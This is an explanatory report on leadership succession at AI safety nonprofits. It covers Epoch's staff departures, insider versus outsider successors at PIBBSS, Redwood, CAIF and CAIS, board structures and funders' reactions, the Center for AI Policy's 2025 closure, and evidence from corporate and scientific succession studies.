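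Epoch had a problem with trust before Mechanize. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known math test for AI, and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch had told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Sevilla called this a mistake and promised to tell all contributors in future. Epoch now publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. It also has its own board, which was probably not a response to Mechanize because it dates from early 2025, when Epoch separated from the charity that had been its legal home.

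### Epoch's staff, money and output

Epoch grew in 2025 despite the departures. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* and its 2025 report (Epoch AI, 2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $7 million | $10.3 million |
| Money spent | $3 million | $5 million |
| Reports and papers | About 20 | 14 |
| Short data analyses | 14 | 38 |
| Newsletter issues | About 4 | 40 |
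| Website users | 229,000 | 987,000 |

The loss of experienced researchers could explain why Epoch published fewer reports and papers. But Epoch also chose to publish shorter pieces every week because AI was moving so fast, and the two causes are hard to separate. It ended the year with 21 full-time staff, six fewer than it had hoped for if fundraising went well. The four departures could account for most of that gap. Money probably wasn't the main obstacle, since Epoch raised about as much in 2025 as it had planned to raise over two years.

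Leong's worry about funding has not come true so far. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. The decision on that grant may have come before the news, so later grants are better evidence of how funders reacted. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave another $22.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*, more than all its grants to Epoch through April 2025 combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported MIRI's fundraiser, gave $646,000 in 2026.

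Epoch's standing with its readers is harder to measure. Its 2025 report quotes a researcher who called it "highly trusted by all camps", but Epoch chose which comments to print. Epoch discloses that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all paid for its work, and that it invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. A reader who already doubts its neutrality will still find more to worry about at Epoch than at METR, which takes no money from AI companies.

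### What a successor has to deal with

Cook inherited a dispute about whether CLR's work does any good. The argument against the work would be just as strong if Clifton had stayed, and a donor who accepts it has little reason to give to CLR, however well Cook runs it. But Cook can respond to the argument openly, choose projects that seem less likely to backfire, and hire people who want to come despite knowing about the dispute. Clifton also made Cook's job easier by stepping down once he no longer shared CLR's priorities, helping with the handover, and still hoping that people working on s-risks would succeed by their own standards.

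Sevilla remained Epoch's director and had to deal with the consequences of the departures. Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett's new company relied on skills similar to those used at Epoch, and they had not argued that Epoch's research was worthless. This made people ask what Epoch's work was for and what its staff might do with it next. Sevilla could explain Epoch's neutrality, but proving that an organization is trustworthy takes years of disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results that its funders may not like.

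Epoch publishes most of its data, so people who distrust its motives can still check its figures. Such distrust could do much more damage to an organization like METR, which needs AI companies to let its staff examine unreleased models.

Epoch emerged with far more money and growth than CLR, but this doesn't mean that an organization can survive doubts about its trustworthiness more easily than doubts about its mission. Interest in Epoch's data was growing along with the AI industry, while very few donors are concerned about s-risks even now. CLR also lost its executive director and then its research director within a year, whereas Epoch's director stayed. If Sevilla had joined Mechanize too, Epoch's funders would have faced a much harder decision.

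## Choosing a successor: co-founders, colleagues and outside hires

Because Sevilla stayed, Epoch's board did not have to look for a new director. A board that needs one can promote a colleague, turn to another founder or hire from outside. Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues (2019), in *CEO selection as risk-taking*, reduce the difference between these options to how much the candidate knows about the organization and how much the board knows about the candidate. Colleagues and co-founders do well on both. An outsider may be more talented than anyone on a staff of ten, but the board has to judge that from interviews and references, and the outsider has to learn the research agenda from scratch.

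Before comparing candidates, the board needs to decide what job it is filling. The outgoing leader may have managed the staff, directed the research and raised the money, and one successor may not be able to do all three. The board can then consider whether anyone already at the nonprofit could do the job, whether it has time for an outside search, and what part of the job the outgoing leader should keep.

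Boards of AI safety nonprofits have usually chosen insiders. At ARC, MIRI, CLR, PIBBSS and Redwood Research, everyone who took over between 2015 and 2025 already worked there. This is unusual for nonprofits. *Making Founder Successions Work* (Tuomala, Yeh and Milway, 2018) cites a survey in which nonprofits filled only 30% of their key leadership roles by internal promotion, about half the rate at companies.

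| Organization | Who took over | Search | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2024 | Two colleagues | No open search known | Team prepared "for a while"; founder joined the board |
| Redwood Research, around 2023 | A co-founder | No open search known | Former chief executive became board chair |
| Constellation, by late 2026 | A colleague, as interim | No open search known | Founder became an adviser |
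| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | One of two co-CEOs | None needed | Both founders stayed |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | An outsider | Public, with a search firm | New post; research director stayed |
| Center for AI Safety, 2026 | An outsider, as president | No open search known | New post; founder stayed in charge |

### Promoting colleagues: PIBBSS

Ammann (2024) wrote in *New Executive Team & Board* that she had not considered leaving PIBBSS until her future boss at ARIA encouraged her to apply. She and her colleagues still had some time to prepare before the announcement on July 1, 2024, though she did not say how much.

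Her two successors divided the job. Dušan Nešić continued to run operations, as he had for about two years. Lucas Teixeira, who had joined as a research manager a little over eight months earlier, took charge of research, according to Nora Ammann. He had had little time to learn a founder's way of thinking, but he had been working directly with the researchers PIBBSS supported, and both men had been revising its plans with Ammann.

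PIBBSS set up its board, made up of Ammann and four other members, as part of the same transition. The board therefore probably had little say in who took over, and Ammann and her team seem to have made the choice themselves. They knew the candidates better than anyone else. But a founder may favor people who will continue her plans, and an independent reviewer can help check for that.

PIBBSS has since expanded and changed its name to Principles of Intelligence. *Principles of Intelligence is hiring*, a notice from early 2026, advertised for researchers to join an in-house division that studies how neural networks work internally, and for someone to run the fellowship from start to finish. Ammann had started PIBBSS to bring ideas from other sciences into AI safety, so an in-house team working on neural networks considerably extends its agenda. The new leaders may deserve credit for this,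 although PIBBSS had begun to update its plans before Ammann left.

It is unclear whether Teixeira and Nešić still lead PIBBSS. Its growth is good evidence that it could manage without its founder, but weaker evidence that these two were the right choice. Ammann probably has little time to help them now because she runs ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which has a budget of about £60 million, according to MATS's *Nora Ammann*.

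### Handing over to a co-founder: Redwood Research

Redwood Research already had a second founder, Buck Shlegeris, who could take over. It says he has worked on its research since mid-2021. Nate Thomas was chief executive for two years, so if he started around then, the handover took place around 2023.

A co-founder is one of the safest choices a board can make. Staff and funders already know the person, who may have shaped the agenda as much as the departing chief executive did. But the choice does little to reduce the organization's dependence on a few people, because it relied on two founders and now relies mostly on one. A co-founder may also prefer research to management. Redwood's biography of Shlegeris describes his work as "research and writing", so other people presumably do much of the managing.

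Thomas became chair of the board, on which Shlegeris also has a seat. Wendy Kopp regretted a similar arrangement at Teach For America, the teaching charity she founded. She left to run an international version of the charity and became chair of the original, partly to mentor the two insiders who had succeeded her. She later told Tuomala and colleagues that the charity needed an assertive chair, but that when she asserted herself she risked looking like an overbearing founder. She was also effectively her successors' boss, which made it harder to mentor them.

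Other charities reported the same difficulty. Tuomala and colleagues asked charities whether founders had helped in their new roles. Where the founder had mentored the new leader, 58% of respondents saw a positive effect if the founder was on the board, 75% if the founder was an adviser and 80% if the founder was still on the staff. Founders on the board were more useful in setting strategy, where 74% of respondents saw a positive effect, compared with 36% for founders on the staff. This suggests Ammann and Thomas were better placed to help with large decisions than to teach their successors the job. Shlegeris probably needed less teaching than most because he was also a founder, and he has now been chief executive for about as long as Thomas was, or longer.

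Thomas went on to run Constellation, the research center in Berkeley, and has since left that job too. By March 2026, The Org listed him as a founder and adviser. Nicole Ross, who had led Constellation's events and briefings team, was still interim CEO in early December, according to the center. If she took over directly from Thomas, the interim period has lasted at least eight months.

Promoting Ross left her old job vacant, and Alexandra Bates now fills it, also as an interim. CLR likewise lost its head of community building when it promoted Cook. An interim leader whom everyone knows gives a board time to search properly. But the longer the search takes, the harder it gets to recruit senior staff or make long-term promises to funders, because nobody knows who will be in charge. Constellation's work has evidently continued, since it lists 33 staff and supports fellowships for Anthropic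 and OpenAI as well as its own.

### From two chief executives to one: Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities is a much larger charity that studies animal welfare, global health and AI. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018 and ran it together as it grew to more than 60 staff. In 2024 Davis became sole CEO. Wildeford stayed to work on AI projects and kept an advisory post at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank the charity sponsored.

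Rethink Priorities attributed the change to its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI. Davis, the remaining co-leader, had already been doing the job for about six years, so the organization didn't need to search for a successor or train one.

The following year, some projects took longer than expected because the charity was short of capacity. It was also preparing to spin out the think tank and had several other changes among its senior staff. It is impossible to tell how much of the delay, if any, came from having one chief executive instead of two.

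A ten-person nonprofit could copy this arrangement, but its leader would have less support from other staff. Davis had a chief operating officer and departments with their own specialists. At a small research group, the co-leader who steps back may be the only person who understands half of the work.

### Hiring from outside: the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funds and carries out research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. In spring 2026 it was looking for its first CEO.

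CAIF used a search firm, SCHC Advisors, to screen applications. Candidates had a screening interview, then a series of interviews with trustees at which they presented their vision for CAIF, and finally a meeting with the full board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer*. The job paid £90,000 to £140,000. Welcome to the Jungle's *Managing Director, Cooperative AI Foundation*, an earlier, undated advertisement, offered £80,000 to £100,000.

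Applications closed on April 27. On September 8, CAIF announced that it had chosen Brigit Goebelbecker, who would start in October. That was more than five months from the deadline to her first day, not counting the time needed to define and advertise the job. A charity whose leader leaves within weeks of announcing their departure, as Muehlhauser did at MIRI, would need an interim leader while it ran a search like CAIF's.

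Goebelbecker had spent two years working on strategy at the British government's AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that she has degrees in public policy and business and co-founded a nonprofit that recruits people into social-impact work. CAIF had asked for a well-developed understanding of cooperative AI, but in its announcement it emphasized her experience in strategy and team building. It could give these more weight because its research director, Lewis Hammond, was staying.

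CAIF also wanted someone willing to change things, and told applicants that its activities, research priorities and even its idea of what cooperative AI means might have to evolve. An outsider is less attached to the old plans, so an outside hire is more reasonable here than at a charity whose board wants to continue a founder's agenda. Goebelbecker has been in the job for about two months at most, so there are no results to judge yet.

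### An outside president under a founder: the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, hired a senior outsider while its founder, Dan Hendrycks, remained executive director. On June 2, 2026, it named Devin Kim to the new post of president. Kim had been an early employee of the AI company xAI, where he led work on research infrastructure and on tools for the later stages of training its Grok models.

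Devin Kim, president of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), is responsible for its research mission, strategy and relations with policymakers, according to *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). On the day it announced Kim's appointment, CAIS also launched an institute in Washington, with its own executive director, to work with national security agencies. On June 29, CAIS announced that Phil Lau, a former Google executive, would run its operations and programs (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

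This arrangement has no deadline, so Hendrycks can introduce Kim to funders and explain past decisions for as long as necessary, and the board can watch Kim at work before it has to consider him as a successor. If the arrangement fails, CAIS still has its founder. Nothing suggests that Hendrycks plans to leave, but the arrangement would make CAIS better prepared if he did.

The division of authority is less clear, because an executive director would normally expect the final say on strategy and the research mission. If staff keep taking important questions to Hendrycks, CAIS will depend on him as much as before. Kim also faces a harder task than Goebelbecker, who can leave research to a colleague who knows the field. Kim has experience building advanced AI systems, but he has to learn how CAIS chooses its research while already leading the organization. CAIS has filled several senior posts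 quickly, and it is too early to say what difference the appointments have made.

### Do insiders or outsiders do better?

Most of the evidence comes from companies, and it slightly favors insiders. *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) combined 60 samples covering 13,578 changes of chief executive and found that performance tended to fall in the short term. In the long term, insiders improved performance, while outsiders made more changes to strategy, which hurt performance.

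But struggling companies are more likely to hire outsiders, so a simple comparison can make outsiders seem responsible for problems they inherited. Quigley and colleagues note that studies that account for this usually find little difference on average. They suspected that outsiders might still be riskier, even if they were no worse on average.

To test this, they studied 1,027 new chief executives who took over at small, midsize and large public companies in the US between 2006 and 2011. They measured each company's return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything it owns), subtracted the typical figure for its industry, and compared the first four years under the new leader with the two years before. They also made two comparisons between companies in similar situations.

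| Comparison | Insiders, change of 2 points or less | Outsiders, change of 2 points or less | Insiders, change of more than 6 points | Outsiders, change of more than 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,027 successions | 45.3% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| 133 pairs with the same industry, year and similar earlier profits | 53.3% | 43.6% | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| 326 pairs about equally likely to hire an outsider | 42.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 35.6% |

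Outsiders produced more large changes, both good and bad, in every comparison. The gap shrank from about 13 percentage points to between 4 and 8 when Quigley and colleagues compared similar companies, so part of the original gap came from the kind of company that hires outsiders.

A funder that supports 20 organizations might accept the risk of an outside hire, because one excellent leader could make up for a bad one elsewhere. The staff and board of a single charity can't spread the risk this way, since they have only one leader at a time. A large company can survive a few bad years, but a ten-person charity might lose its best researchers and its main grant. Hiring an outsider makes most sense when the current program is failing anyway, or when no insider could do the job.

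The distinction between insiders and outsiders is blurry in such a young field. Quigley and colleagues counted anyone who had joined the company in the two years before taking over as an outsider. By that standard, Teixeira was an outsider at PIBBSS, as was Soares at MIRI in 2015. But people in AI safety often know each other before they become colleagues, and the board of a charity this small can learn a lot about someone in eight months.

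Evidence from outside business is thinner and more mixed. Advisory Board (2018), a health care consultancy, describes a five-year study in which hospitals that changed chief executive did worse than those that didn't. The researchers still suggested that hospitals needing a new chief executive may want to hire from outside. Hospitals do broadly similar work, so an experienced executive arrives knowing much of the job. That is much less true of a group like ARC, whose agenda few outsiders understand.

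*Leadership succession and the performance of nonprofit organizations* compared 15 changes of leader at Chinese environmental groups and found four combinations of conditions that led to good results. These conditions included the founder's remaining control, the quality of the board and the successor's approach to strategy. With only 15 cases, the combinations may not hold elsewhere, but the study gives reason to doubt that either internal or external successors are always best.

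### Does it help if the founder stays?

Tuomala and colleagues at Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, argue that the best arrangement is an inside successor with the founder still involved. They drew on 106 founder transitions between 2009 and 2015, from a random sample of 2,000 US charities with more than $3 million in revenue, and on a survey of board members and nonprofit leaders that covered another 202 transitions.

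| Result | Founder stays, inside successor | All other founder transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than at comparison charities | 47% | 39% |
| Successor stayed more than three years | 73% | 65% |
| Charity called the transition a success | 88% | 69% |

The first two differences are too small to mean much. If they come from the 106 transitions in the tax data, as seems likely, each has a standard error of at least about nine points however the cases divide between the two groups, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance. The third difference is large enough to take seriously, but it is based on people's opinions of their own organizations.

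In the survey, 24% of founder transitions were involuntary, and a founder whom the board has just fired is unlikely to stay and help. Transitions in which the founder stayed may therefore have gone better partly because the founder and the board were on good terms. A fairer test would compare founders who stayed with founders who left amicably, and inside successors with outside ones in each group.

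The interviews do include an outside hire that went wrong, at Citizen Schools, a youth charity. The founder's preferred successor was the charity's president, Emily McCann, who had been there for ten years but doubted that she was ready. The board hired an outsider, who resigned after 19 difficult months, and McCann then took the job. She told Tuomala and colleagues that watching the outsider had convinced her that she could lead in her own way. It may therefore help for a board to ask a hesitant insider what would make the job acceptable before looking elsewhere.

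### Why one leader may need two successors

A founder who runs a research nonprofit usually manages the organization and chooses its research problems, two jobs that require different knowledge. Managing budgets, contracts and staff is similar from one charity to another, so a good manager can learn the local details fairly quickly. Choosing the next research problem requires years of experience in the subject and knowledge of what the group has already tried.

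Few people can both manage an organization and direct its research. Suppose that one in five employees could do the first job, one in five could do the second, and the two abilities are unrelated. In a staff of ten, the chance that at least one person could do both jobs is about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰), but the chance that each job has at least one person who could do it is about 80%. If good researchers tend to dislike management, the chance of finding one person for both is even lower.

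PIBBSS, CLR and MIRI have all split leadership between a manager and someone who focuses on research or strategy. ARC was able to give both jobs to Hilton because he already knew its research agenda well.

Splitting the job also makes an outside hire less risky. The board can recruit a manager from a large pool of candidates and leave the research agenda with someone who already understands it, as CAIF did. If the new manager does badly, the research can probably continue while the board looks for another.

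The two leaders will sometimes disagree, most likely about money. A research director may want to hire another scientist when the chief executive wants to protect the reserves. One solution is to give the chief executive the final say on the budget and the research director the final say on which projects it funds.

The board can also agree in advance on how to settle disputes. Right To Play, a children's charity based in Toronto, did this when its founder, Johann Koss, stayed on to work with his successor. Any disagreement would go first to the board chair, then to a committee and finally to the full board. Koss told Tuomala and colleagues that the two men sometimes disagreed but never had to take an issue to the board.

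## What boards and funders do when a leader leaves

Right To Play's board could promise to settle disputes between a founder and a successor because a charity's board has authority over both. But a board rarely controls the charity's funding, and a successor whom the main funders don't trust may not stay in the job long.

### What the law asks of a board

In the United States, a nonprofit board's duties come mainly from state law. Directors must take reasonable care over their decisions and put the charity's interests ahead of their own, and the state's attorney general can sue them if they don't. A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive, replace other directors or close the organization. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and has served on many boards, compares the board to an owner.

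British trustees have similar responsibilities. They control a charity's work, management and administration on behalf of its beneficiaries, according to *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, an entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales. They can leave daily work to a chief executive but remain responsible for it.

British trustees normally serve unpaid, so a salaried chief executive is usually not one of them. Cook runs CLR but isn't a trustee, so the trustees can easily discuss his performance without him. In the US, a chief executive may also be a voting director, as Christiano is at ARC. He should leave the room when the board discusses whether to keep him, which would leave two people to decide.

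A board must also keep the charity to its legal purpose, but this gives a founder's research agenda very little protection. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) summarizes CLR's main purpose as advancing education about emerging technologies such as AI, and adds that CLR may also pursue other charitable purposes the trustees choose. The summary doesn't mention s-risks. If Clifton's successor had wanted to study AI and unemployment instead, the trustees could probably have agreed without changing CLR's constitution.

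### Who sits on the boards

The boards of ARC, MIRI and CLR all include people who run the organization or used to.

| Board | Members | Current or former leaders on it | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3 | Christiano | 2 |
| MIRI | 5 | Yudkowsky, Soares | 3 |
| CLR | 6 | Clifton, Taylor | 4 |

If every member votes and a simple majority decides, the independent directors on each board can overrule its current and former leaders, but only if they all vote together. One loyal friend of the leaders among them is enough to prevent it. At ARC, the independent directors are Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin, according to Alignment Research Center.

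Boards like these know a lot about the work. Shlegeris directs alignment research, so he can judge whether a candidate to lead ARC understands the subject. Clifton can tell CLR's other trustees whether its new research answers the doubts that made him step down. Four of the five trustees named in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2021) are still on CLR's board, and that continuity must have helped when CLR lost two leaders in 2025. The fifth, co-founder Jonas Vollmer, is now an adviser.

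The same closeness makes it harder for board members to be independent. ARC and Redwood probably want to hire some of the same people, so if the best candidate to succeed Christiano worked at Redwood, Shlegeris would have reason to want that person both to move and to stay. Taylor, who led CLR alongside Cook, now helps oversee him. Bourgon answers to a board that includes Soares, and MIRI said in 2023 that Soares would keep a central role in setting its strategy. If that strategy fails, the board may find it easier to blame the chief executive than two of its own members.

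Conflict-of-interest policies work best for the more obvious conflicts, such as those over money and jobs. CLR has told the regulator that it has one for its trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. But such a policy can't make a trustee willing to dismiss an old friend.

Recruiting directors more widely could help. One academic who commented on *Open board recruitment should be a norm* recommended directors from outside the effective altruism movement, where many AI safety groups recruit, partly because outsiders would have fewer conflicts of interest. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, has partly done this. It says its directors include academics at George Washington University and Cambridge. These academics know the field but have careers elsewhere.

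Two other GovAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the four OpenAI directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Staff who joined a ten-person nonprofit to work with its founder could put the same pressure on their board.

### Karnofsky's criticism and the replies to it

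Karnofsky thinks the usual nonprofit board is badly designed because its members have complete power over an organization to which they give a few hours a year. It is also often unclear what each member is responsible for, and only the other members can remove them. This last point applies to the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where existing trustees choose new ones by vote, according to its *Trustees' report* (2022).

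These weaknesses matter most when a leader leaves. In the LessWrong discussion of *Nonprofit boards are weird*, one nonprofit's chief executive told Karnofsky that a healthy organization's board faces an extremely important decision perhaps once every three to five years. When that decision comes, the board often lacks the information to decide well, so it has to delay or guess.

Karnofsky's main test for a director is whether they would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would help the mission. He is especially wary of directors who pay little attention to the organization but greatly value their friendship with the person running it. The directors of ARC, MIRI and CLR probably pay closer attention than most, because several of them have spent years on the same problems, but they may also place more value on their friendship with the chief executive.

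Karnofsky borrows a traffic-light system from the investor Reid Hoffman for directors who have doubts about a leader. Green means the chief executive makes the decisions and the board advises. Red means the board has decided to find someone else. Yellow means the board is unsure, and it should agree in advance how long the yellow period will last and what would end it, because a leader under indefinite suspicion can't get much done.

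Karnofsky thinks a very small nonprofit needs only two or three board members if the worst likely result of a weak board is that a modest budget is wasted, and if the founder trusts them to fire him if necessary. ARC's board is that small, but it has made some large decisions. Karnofsky thinks a board should look closely at any plan to double the staff or to transfer a third of the organization's valuable assets to a group it doesn't control. ARC probably transferred at least that much when METR left in 2023, and the rapid growth Christiano predicted could soon double its staff.

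Some readers thought Karnofsky had the wrong kind of organization in mind. One argued that many small groups are one person's project, so the choice is between keeping the founder and a "zombie org that probably dies shortly". On this view, the board should mostly support the founder, and close the organization in an orderly way when its donors want that. ARC's results in 2025 are a counterexample, although Christiano was still helping with some of the research.

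One reader questioned whether the board is the only check on a chief executive, since large funders of small organizations often investigate them thoroughly and have enormous power over them. Another thought directors have very little power until the chief executive leaves, when they briefly have the power to choose a successor. Both points seem right for AI safety nonprofits, where a board might choose a chief executive once in five years while funders use their power at every grant renewal.

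Every new organization needs its own board, and good board members are scarce. In another reply, a reader suggested that groups with a lot of funding from effective altruists take most of their directors from a trained pool that the main funders trust, and pay a shared service to run their boards and recruit new chief executives. This would help a charity that has never run an executive search, but it would give funders influence over the board as well as the budget. The reader admitted that it could backfire badly if the people in control did a poor job.

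Directors also need to agree on what the organization is for before they can tell whether a new leader is failing. *How to structure a non profit board* recommends defining success far more specifically than "reduce AI x-risk" (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI). This is particularly useful after a founder leaves, because until then success may have meant whatever the founder thought was going well.

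### How funders respond to a new leader

Perhaps only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety groups get money, and together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). They also seek out people to found new organizations, so in some cases the funder chose the founder before the organization existed.

Funders can reasonably judge the applicant when a project has no results yet. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes a set of questions for grantmakers, including whether the applicant is the right person for the project and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Open Philanthropy's published considerations for AI governance grants included an applicant's track record and strategic judgment. When the leader changes, the funder's earlier answers to these questions go out of date, even if the staff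 and the plan stay the same.

Investors in private funds often negotiate a "key-person clause", which lets them stop committing new money if a named manager leaves. A funder that makes one-year grants hardly needs such a clause, because it can decline to renew the grant.

Short grants also give a successor little time to produce results. If a leader leaves in June and the board takes five months to find a replacement, roughly as long as CAIF took, the new leader will have about two months of work to show when the main grant comes up for renewal in January. With a year of reserves, the charity could survive a refusal and apply again once the new leader has more to show.

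CLR was in that position. Between its registration in 2021 and the end of 2024, just before Clifton stepped down, it took in about £2.6 million more than it spent, according to figures in the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. If it kept all of this, it had enough to cover about 13 months of spending. Its income had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, from £3.04 million to £2.31 million, so someone comparing CLR's finances before and after the handover could easily blame the new leaders for a decline that began before they took over.

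When a charity relies on one or two large donors, as MIRI does, those donors can in effect veto the board's choice of successor without sitting on the board. Having several funders does less to reduce this problem if they all ask the same few people for advice.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its founding director, Thomas Larsen, left in 2024, and it closed the following year when it ran out of money. His successor, Jason Green-Lowe, has written about both events at length, so CAIP's failure is unusually well documented, though mostly from his point of view.

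| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | CAIP starts with four volunteers |
| August 2023 | Larsen announces CAIP publicly |
| Winter 2023 | CAIP makes its first professional hires; much of the original team soon leaves |
| Spring 2024 | Larsen leaves; Green-Lowe, the legislative director, takes over |
| 2024 | CAIP raises money easily and hires as fast as it can |
| January 2025 | The team reaches ten people |
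| Early 2025 | Several major funders refuse to support CAIP |
| May 2025 | Green-Lowe appeals to the public with about $150,000 left |
| June 2025 | CAIP stops work |

CAIP kept its agenda after its leader changed. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Thomas Larsen, 2023) described a plan to give the government a "stop button for AI" through hardware monitoring, licensing and strict liability. Under Green-Lowe, CAIP turned similar ideas into a model bill in April 2024. A year later it rewrote the bill to appeal more to Republicans, shifting some of the work from government officials to private auditors.

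CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of the three bills became law. Most of this work probably happened after Larsen left, because CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year.

Funders' opinions of CAIP changed much faster than its work did. Green-Lowe said that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He listed eight funders that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and MIRI.

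### Did Larsen's departure close CAIP?

Some of the evidence suggests that Larsen's departure influenced donors. They backed CAIP when it was four volunteers with no political experience, then refused when it had a government relations team of three, each with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. Larsen was well connected in AI safety, and one reader of Green-Lowe's posts guessed that funders had given because they knew and trusted him. Green-Lowe at first wrote that the departure counted against CAIP but shouldn't have been decisive. He later agreed with another reader who thought funders had placed far too much weight on it.

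The funders gave other reasons. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it valued the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and that the group's lobbying record wasn't strong enough. It added that several other advocacy groups were now doing great work and that there wasn't enough money for them all. Longview said it had found more promising opportunities in AI policy. Neither funder mentioned Larsen in the rejections that Green-Lowe published. A manager at another fund, who had worked at CAIP, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising.

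CAIP's legal status may have put off some donors too. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction, and many foundations can't easily fund one. Press coverage had also made it riskier for well-known donors to be associated with AI lobbying. But similar groups faced the same obstacles and still got funding.

Green-Lowe was doing the hiring in 2024, so at least some of the money CAIP raised easily that year probably arrived after Larsen had left. This suggests that donors weren't immediately alarmed, but many of CAIP's grants wouldn't have come up for renewal until 2025, so the timing is inconclusive.

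The two explanations also overlap. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen left because political change had proved harder than he expected, he thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligent AI arrived, and he preferred research and writing to CAIP's daily work. A funder who heard this could have stopped giving because the founder doubted the strategy, regardless of who was in charge. One former employee thought CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than its supporters had assumed. CAIP had hired too quickly, and disagreements about its direction had contributed to the early departure of two founding team members.

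The funders' view of CAIP's strategy and performance was therefore probably the main cause, and Larsen's departure worsened that view. CAIP probably would not have been safe even if he had stayed, because he would have had to ask funders to support a plan he no longer believed in.

Clearer instructions from funders might have helped Green-Lowe more than they would have helped Larsen, who already knew many people in AI safety. Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish written criteria and score applications against them, as government programs for homeless shelters had done in his previous job. He said he never learned how many meetings or changes to bills Open Philanthropy expected for $2 million. One grantmaker objected that charities would chase the targets, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings. That is a danger, but a funder could avoid much of it by telling a new leader privately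 what would justify another year's funding.

CAIP had almost no time to respond to the refusals. In 2024 Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding and recruiting an employee but only about one hour raising the money for that person's salary for the year, so he reasonably concluded that money wasn't the problem. This left CAIP with ten people to pay and no guaranteed income. By May 2025 it was spending $133,000 a month and had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks.

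Small donors couldn't easily fill the gap. One commenter warned that when every major funder has passed on a charity, they may know something bad that they won't say in public. Another liked CAIP's work but wouldn't give alone, because a donation would achieve little if CAIP closed anyway. This commenter would have joined a scheme that collected the money only if enough others gave. Green-Lowe pointed to a smaller fundraiser that worked this way, with a minimum of $50,000, or about 11 days of CAIP's spending. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* soon reported that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding. CAIP's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reported that in its last normal week, its staff finished estimating the cost of carrying out their model bill.

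## Whether such an organization should outlast its founder

CAIP closed because it ran out of money. A board can also choose to close an organization when its founder leaves, while there is still enough money to pay the staff for a few months and give the rest to another charity. Or the board can keep the name and the reserves and let a new leader choose different problems to work on. ARC, CLR and PIBBSS found someone to continue their work, but it isn't obvious that this is always the right choice.

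### The case for ending or rebuilding

A funder who supports a ten-person research group is mostly betting on the leader's judgment about which problems matter. When the leader leaves, the staff and the money remain, but the reason for putting them together may be gone. If no funder would start the same organization today with the successor in charge, funders might do better to support the best of the staff wherever they most want to work.

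A successor may also continue an agenda after the reasons for it are gone. Founders know why they chose their agenda, so they are well placed to notice when those reasons no longer apply. Soares and Yudkowsky could give up most of MIRI's research because it had been largely theirs. Someone the board has just appointed to continue the work would find it much harder to give up, and might not know which assumptions it depended on.

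The third argument is that newcomers may do better work than the founder's colleagues. Good evidence from the life sciences supports this, although it doesn't apply directly to nonprofits.

### What happened to research fields when a star died

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They took the papers each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used a search algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find other papers on the same subject as each one. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts and ignores who cites or works with whom, so the results aren't biased toward the scientist's friends.

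The study compared 3,076 narrow subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The total rose by about 5%, too little to rule out chance. The outsiders took about five years to fully offset the collaborators' decline.

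The outsiders' additional papers were mostly influential ones, judging by how often other scientists eventually cited them.

| Rank of paper by citations, among all papers from the same year | Change in outsiders' papers after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
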